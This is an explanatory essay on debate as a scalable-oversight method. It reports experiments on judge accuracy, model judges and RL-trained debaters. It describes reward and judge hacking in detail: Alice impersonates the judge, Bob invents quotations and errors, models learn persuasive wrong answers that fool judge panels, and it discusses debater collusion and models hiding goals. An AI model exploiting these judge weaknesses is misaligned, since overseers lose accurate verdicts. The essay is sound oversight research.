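If Nora can't check an objection to the proof, she has to decide whether to believe the critic or the proposer. She might follow whichever has been right more often, but a deceptive critic could earn her trust on questions she can check and abuse it on those she can't. The debate would have to continue until it reached a step she could check, as the recursive protocols require. Asking her to think harder may not be enough. When Kenton and colleagues asked their judges to reason before answering, accuracy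 stayed the same or fell, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. In the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For tasks like these, a single independent critique can replace a full debate and uses less computation. But the judges could usually act on the first objection, so there was little left to settle in a second round. We can't tell from this result whether rebuttals would help when the first objection is too hard to check, or when the critic is lying and the proposer needs a chance to answer.

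### Measuring the reward for honesty

Judge accuracy depends on how often the model tells the truth, as well as on the protocol. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the extreme example of a judge that believes whatever the model chooses to say. Such a judge provides no oversight, but its accuracy will be high because current models are mostly truthful. In the paper's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of the school mathematics problems.

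They propose measuring the agent score difference instead, where the agent is the model under oversight. It compares how much the judge believes the agent when it argues for the true answer with how much the judge believes it when it argues for the false one:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

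Suppose the judge assigns 80% probability to the true answer when the agent defends it, and 60% to the false answer when the agent defends that. The agent then scores higher by log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29, when it is honest. A second judge assigns 100% to whichever answer the agent defends. Both judges favour the agent's answer every time, so they are equally accurate however often the agent lies. But the second judge's score difference is zero, so training on her verdicts would give the agent no reason to prefer the truth.

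When identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 80%, the false one gets 20%, and the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 1.39. In this case, the measure contains the same information as the judge's own score. It is more useful for comparing debate with other protocols, because it doesn't require assuming how often a consultant would lie.

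Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as agents. Their version of the score runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, while a judge with no help scored 1.24 and a judge that read one argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge also asked questions, scored 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

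For simultaneous debate, these scores mean that the judge gave the true answer about four percentage points more than it did with no help, a small gain on 100 easy questions. Debaters who earned more from the judge also produced larger score differences, which fits the trend Khan and colleagues found. But the same was true when the judge read a single argument, so the trend alone doesn't show that having an opponent matters.

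The score difference may transfer to future systems better than accuracy does, because it measures the incentive that training would act on and doesn't depend on future models being as truthful as current ones. It still depends on the judge's beliefs and on the assumption that a model told to lie does so about as well as one that lies without being told to.

An average can also hide a rare incentive to deceive. Suppose the difference is 0.29 on 99 questions, but on one more the judge gives the lie 90% and the truth only 5%, a difference of about −2.9. The average is still 0.26, but a model that could recognise that question would gain by lying on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst differences as well, since one piece of faulty code that the judge misses could cause a disaster.

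### How closely models resemble human judges

A model judging questions from MMLU may have seen them, with their answers, during training. This would raise the judge's score without debate and leave less room for debate to improve it. Prior exposure can't be the whole reason that debate helped so little on closed tasks, because the judges still made many mistakes there, but the size of the effect is unknown. The BoolQ articles raise the same problem, since models have usually learned much of what is in Wikipedia.

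Models may also be less used to judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that companies' training prepares them more for answering questions directly, and suggest training judges on debates first. If they are right, the weak results on closed tasks would partly reflect the judges' lack of practice.

Model judges have some biases that would be odd in a person. Kenton and colleagues' judges often favoured an answer because of its position in the transcript, more so in debates than in other protocols. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that among eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often, but still sometimes, when the answers swapped places. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring one side on average, but it does not prevent wrong verdicts in individual debates.

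Language models' bias towards text from their own model family is harder to remove. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, possibly because of this bias. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge came from the same family as the debaters, so it may have found the critics easier to understand than a person would, or shared more of the critics' blind spots.

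According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), model judges' preferences also change markedly depending on which pair of answers they are comparing, though less so when they must first write down their criteria. A debater chooses part of what the judge compares, so it could exploit this inconsistency.

Studies that compare model and human judges directly give mixed results:

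- In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), models and people rated debate speeches. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores.
- For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled samples of decisions by model judges without seeing the original labels. The models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves.
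- In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did. Their scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

The legal result is weaker evidence against using models in place of people than it looks, because the annotators barely agreed on how comprehensive an answer was (0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their average was therefore unreliable, and even an ideal stand-in could hardly have correlated with it above about 0.5. The same models matched people on 96% to 98% of simpler decisions about whether something occurred in a text. Models may be adequate stand-ins for people on concrete questions but poor ones on matters of degree, where people also disagree.

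None of these studies had a debater trying to win, so they provide only average-case evidence.

The gap between two models is also an imperfect stand-in for the gap between humans and superhuman AI. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles by itself and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, but the gap was much smaller in checking, because testing a stated rule against the examples takes much less skill than finding it. Nora can neither find nor check the proof that no mathematician can follow. A small model and a large one have also learned from similar text, so the large one rarely relies on concepts that are completely foreign to the small one.

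### Which results need human judges

Among results from model judges, comparisons between protocols are the most likely to hold for people, because the same judge's quirks affect both sides of the comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that debate beat randomly assigned consultancy with both human and model judges. In the legal study, the three model judges ranked the systems in the same order despite giving them different scores. But a ranking may reverse when it depends on how judges treat their existing beliefs. Carro and colleagues found that people with false beliefs could improve after a debate, while some models became more attached to theirs.

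A model judge's failure shows what can go wrong under a protocol, and researchers can then test people for the same weakness. Debaters misled both laypeople at OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Pro by exploiting ambiguous questions. That model's mistakes in elementary logic are less informative, because current models and most attentive people would avoid them.

Accuracy levels can't be carried over from model judges to human judges in this way. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, humans judged the same kind of debates better than GPT-4-Turbo did, but a model could do better than humans on other tasks. Claims that debate is safe need even more caution, because a debater trained on rewards from a model judge will learn that model's weaknesses, which human judges may not share.

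Researchers could make human replications cheaper by showing people transcripts that models have already produced. But if debate raised accuracy on closed tasks from 70% to 75%, they would still need about 1,250 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If people and models judged the same transcripts, researchers could also check whether both misjudge the same debates, which they couldn't tell from the two accuracy figures alone.

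## Training debaters to win against a weaker judge

Training debaters with reinforcement learning is the closest available way to test debate against a determined adversary, because the model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever wins. A person arguing for a wrong answer tries whatever comes to mind, and a model that is only prompted keeps writing similar speeches no matter how often it loses.

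Such training takes far more verdicts than people can give, so developers often use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their team's work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that an AI agent can use millions of tokens (word fragments) in one attempt at a task. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. If they are right, a model judge is a stand-in for a person but also part of how debate is meant to be used.

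The main danger is reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. When the reward is a judge's verdict, this is called judge hacking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in that source unless something prevents it. Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding an opponent for exposing the hack.

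### Self-play on the story questions

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. On a debater's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that debater's answer. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The debaters' training did not use the answer key.

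The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but judge accuracy did not improve. After training, the debaters quoted about twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

A second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been used in training, then rated the same models. The debaters' win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but the consultants' were much less so (0.51). Apparently the consultants had learned what persuaded the training judge, while the debaters had learned skills that also worked on other judges.

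It is less clear that the debaters won by refuting each other. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading separate cases from two consultants, compared with 68% after hearing one consultant. The judges' only disadvantage was not having the text, so the experiment was a hard test of the easier kind of gap between judge and debater.

### Mathematics problems with nothing hidden

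In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model more capable than the judge on mathematics problems similar to those in an American school competition. The same network played both debaters, and neither was assigned an answer to defend. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it criticised that solution. The judge then gave eight verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so if six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

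The debating network was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. Flash Lite could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The debating network started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In the baseline, the judge read her solution without any critique. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checked her final answer against the known one. RLVR shows roughly how much the network could learn from a perfect reward. In the other conditions, the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

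They defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58. If it later approves all 75 correct solutions and 24 of the 25 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.17, although its accuracy falls only from 85% to 76%.

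In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, to write in an authoritative tone, and to declare that a problem was flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions after 30% of training, and in nearly all after 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

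When Bob also took part, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

### How much of the gap debate recovered

Kenton and colleagues summarise the improvement as the *performance gap recovered*, which is the share of the distance between the baseline and RLVR that debate covers:

performance gap recovered = (A_debate − A_baseline) / (A_RLVR − A_baseline)

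Each A is the highest accuracy that Alice reached under one form of training, on problems she had not trained on. The peaks were 74.7% for debate, 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for RLVR, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and RLVR, or 45%. At 0%, debate would be no better than the baseline, and at 100% it would be as good as RLVR, which trains with the answers.

The percentage sounds more impressive than a two-point gain, and it is quite sensitive to the RLVR figure, which comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point lower, the result would have been 57%, and one point higher would have made it 37%. The analysis also treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the difference between debate and the baseline look more certain than it is.

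However, comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would in practice. Only someone with an answer key can tell when accuracy has peaked, and developers need debate for tasks that have no answer key. With the baseline, they would see the reward still rising and continue training while the solutions got worse. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak.

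This finding is complicated by Alice's slower learning in the debate condition. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to train Alice. This may be part of why she hacked the judge later. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since her accuracy rose higher than in the baseline and then levelled off. When the researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training, neither showed consistent improvement after about 40% of the run. A baseline with equally slow learning would still be a useful check.

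### What the critic learned

The standard instructions told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only errors that matter. Early in training, Bob often admitted that Alice was right. By the end, he rarely did, and he behaved the same way as a version of Bob instructed to attack the solution. Many debaters in earlier experiments had been reluctant or clumsy liars, and these runs show that reward can remove that reluctance. They also show that a developer can't keep a debater honest just by telling it to be honest.

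Some of Bob's criticisms identified steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe Bob using bold type and capital letters, and demanding that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" mistake.

Bob did much worse damage before the researchers limited the length of his critiques. The judge favoured long arguments, so his critiques grew longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though they can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. Parrish and colleagues had found that people also favour longer arguments.

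Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, comparing him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They intend to keep only Alice's solution when the system is in use, but they warn that a model rewarded for cheating on one task may become more willing to cheat in general. Alice and Bob are the same network, so rewarding Bob for bluffing could make Alice more willing to cheat, and her accuracy on mathematics problems would not reveal whether it had.

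Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, without any critique. Alice hacked this judge even faster than in the baseline. Arnesen and colleagues had found that showing two separate cases side by side worked almost as well as a debate, but their consultants had trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, and the cases were paired only afterwards. A protocol that gives good results may therefore stop working once a model trains against it.

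In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic, Bob, has to improve alongside Alice. Whether he does may depend on the set-up, since they also cite best-of-N experiments in which optimising the critic added little.

### A weaker judge and debaters told to mislead it

To test a larger gap between debater and judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. In the baseline, Alice hacked this weaker judge faster. Debate with one critique helped, and letting Alice reply to the critique helped more, bringing her accuracy nearly to its level in debate with the stronger judge. The reply had not helped with the stronger judge, whose verdicts already held up without it.

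When facing the weaker judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice used capital letters in her reply and made accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both, so a second debater can apparently help a judge even when neither debater behaves well.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. When they used the weaker judge, the researchers also told Bob to lead it to the wrong conclusion. Alice's accuracy still recovered, but Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge still believed him.

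This is encouraging for a model with a bad instruction, which loses nothing by dropping it. But it is little evidence about a model that has acquired its own goal, because such a model might solve every problem correctly during training to keep that goal. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild and leave models that have learned to misbehave for later work.

Another experiment shows how hard it can be to convey the truth to a judge. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained only Bob, this time using the known answers. Bob learned to say correctly whether a solution was right reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

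The rules may explain part of the difficulty. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even if Bob points out a faulty step, the answer could still be correct, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. In the theory's recursive debates, the faulty step would decide the debate.

### A run in which accuracy and judge hacking rose together

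Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

Both teams used a proposer, a critic, a weaker model judge and an RLVR comparison. Wells and colleagues used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an easier set of competition problems, MATH. Their model could already solve most of the problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left room for improvement in both solving and criticising. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference made judge hacking worse in one than in the other.

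Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because Alice's training depends on how much better a correct solution scores than a wrong one. Suppose the judge at first approves 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After Bob learns to bully it, it approves only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now makes more mistakes, yet Alice still earns six times as much for a correct solution as for a wrong one. If Bob wins every time, as he nearly did without a word limit, correct and wrong solutions earn the same and Alice has no reason to improve.

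Alice's judge hacking is more dangerous in this respect because it makes the judge approve wrong solutions, whereas a critic that makes the judge too strict mainly wastes good work. This is reassuring only if developers discard the verdicts after training, because an overseer who relied on them to decide whether to trust a particular answer would be badly misled.

### Does the judge's ability matter, or its distance from the debaters?

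Suppose Nora's skill as a judge stays the same while the systems she judges keep improving. If how easily a system can exploit her depends only on her own ability, researchers could measure her weaknesses today and expect the result to hold for later systems. If it also depends on the gap between her ability and the system's, today's tests will underestimate how easily later systems can exploit her. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the weaker judge can't distinguish these possibilities, because weakening a judge both reduces its ability and widens the gap.

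*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate them by training two small models on school mathematics against several frozen judges, without any debate. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters (B stands for billion) and solved 33% of new problems before training. The last column gives, roughly, the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge had come to accept late in training.

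| Judge | New answers approved, before → after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps | Extent of judge hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 11% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |

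Within each family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. A judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones before training began was a better predictor. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, this ability had a correlation of −0.69 with the extent of judge hacking (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The distance between judge and model had a correlation of −0.30, with an interval that included zero.

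One comparison contradicts the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how quickly the model learns to fool the judge. The half-billion-parameter model faced a 3B judge, and a model three times its size faced a 7B judge. The judge's lead was larger in the first pairing, so the smaller model should have taken longer to fool its judge. Instead, it got halfway to complete acceptance about 3.5 times sooner than the larger model.

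Wang concludes that the evidence favours the judge's ability as an explanation for how far the hacking goes, but that 12 pairings are too few to separate ability from distance formally. The study is also weak evidence about superhuman systems, because the judge was at least as large as the model it judged in all but one pairing, and in that one it solved the problems about as well as the model did. Wang also cites an earlier finding that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour. The results from these small models don't rule out such a change in more capable models.

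The judge's general ability seemed to matter less in the experiments with untrained critics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the critic's advantage over the judge predicted whether debate would help, but the judge's general ability did not. This result is about what a judge gains from a critic, which may depend on something different from how easily a model can fool the judge.

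Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that the result of training against a judge depends on whether the judge works out its own answer. A 4B model answered school mathematics problems with little room for reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The new errors also persuaded judges from other model families and a judge more than three times as large. A panel that required unanimous approval from three model families accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and an average of 65% over three runs after it.

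Unanimity fails here because all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. A model that learns to write plausible errors can fool them all.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, its rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. Telling it to recompute the solution had not worked. Zhou proves that a judge who answers independently, and approves only exact matches, will accept a wrong answer no more often than it makes mistakes itself. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, and the method works best for judges who can solve the problems themselves, who have the least need for debate. Nora can't find the proof she has to judge, so if she insisted on her own answer first, she would reject correct proofs along with wrong ones.

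### A frozen model in place of a person

A frozen judge is in some ways unusually easy to fool. It doesn't learn from its verdicts during training, so a trick that works once will keep working. A person who had read a thousand solutions containing remarks from an imaginary judge would become suspicious, warn colleagues and ask for new rules. People might also immediately see through crude tricks, such as Bob's capital letters.

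In other ways, a person may be easier to exploit than a model. A model doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and the one judging these runs could solve most of the problems itself. A trained debater could discover that Nora gives in after a long argument, trusts anyone who flatters her, or avoids admitting that she has not understood. These weaknesses would rarely appear in training against Flash Lite. A model trained to predict Nora's verdicts and then frozen would have both problems, since it would share many of her biases and could not learn to recognize the debater's tricks.

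Carro and colleagues doubt that automated training pipelines can rely on weaker model judges, because in most of their tests these judges gained less from debate than people did. Kenton and colleagues' judge did benefit, so the doubt doesn't apply to every task or model. Nobody has compared how accurately people judge debates from before and after this kind of training. Arnesen and colleagues' check with a second judge would be a good template for such a study.

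The tasks are also a poor match for the intended case. The measurements were possible because a program can check a final answer in mathematics. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that earlier debate experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions need nuance. Kenton and colleagues recognise the same limitation and expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from a persuasive argument when a question has no objective answer.

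The answer key also let the researchers see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit but not with one. On a task without known answers, they might notice that Bob was winning suspiciously often, but they could not directly tell whether a new rule had fixed the problem.

### What a successful run leaves untested

The debate runs lasted until both players had stopped improving noticeably, but this does not show that the judge has no exploitable weakness left. Like best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If a winning trick turns up once in ten million attempts, a run of one million attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A longer run might find it, and so might a more capable model that produces such tricks more often. Some tricks may also need several unusual steps that bring no reward until all are in place.

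When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, judge hacking appeared sooner. The model's skill at pleasing the judge also carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A judge's weakness on a few training questions could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

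*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about even occasional wrong verdicts. Earlier theorems mostly concern whether an honest debater can win before a known judge. In this paper's model, the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts from its verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. For any number d greater than 1, the paper constructs a problem that the debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The harm from each wrong verdict therefore grows with d. By contrast, a learner who sees the correct answers, apart from k errors, makes close to k extra mistakes in the long run.

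They also construct problems that debaters can learn after a limited number of mistakes if they cooperate, but can never learn if they oppose each other. These are worst cases, and ordinary mathematics problems may not resemble them. Cooperation also brings back the risk that the debaters will collude against the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude. None of the training runs tested a model that was already that misaligned.

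Researchers could search for the remaining weaknesses more directly by training only the dishonest debater and using the answer key to reward it whenever the judge reaches the wrong verdict. Repeating this with several different starting models would make it less likely that every search missed the same trick. In their experiment with the answer key, Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict.
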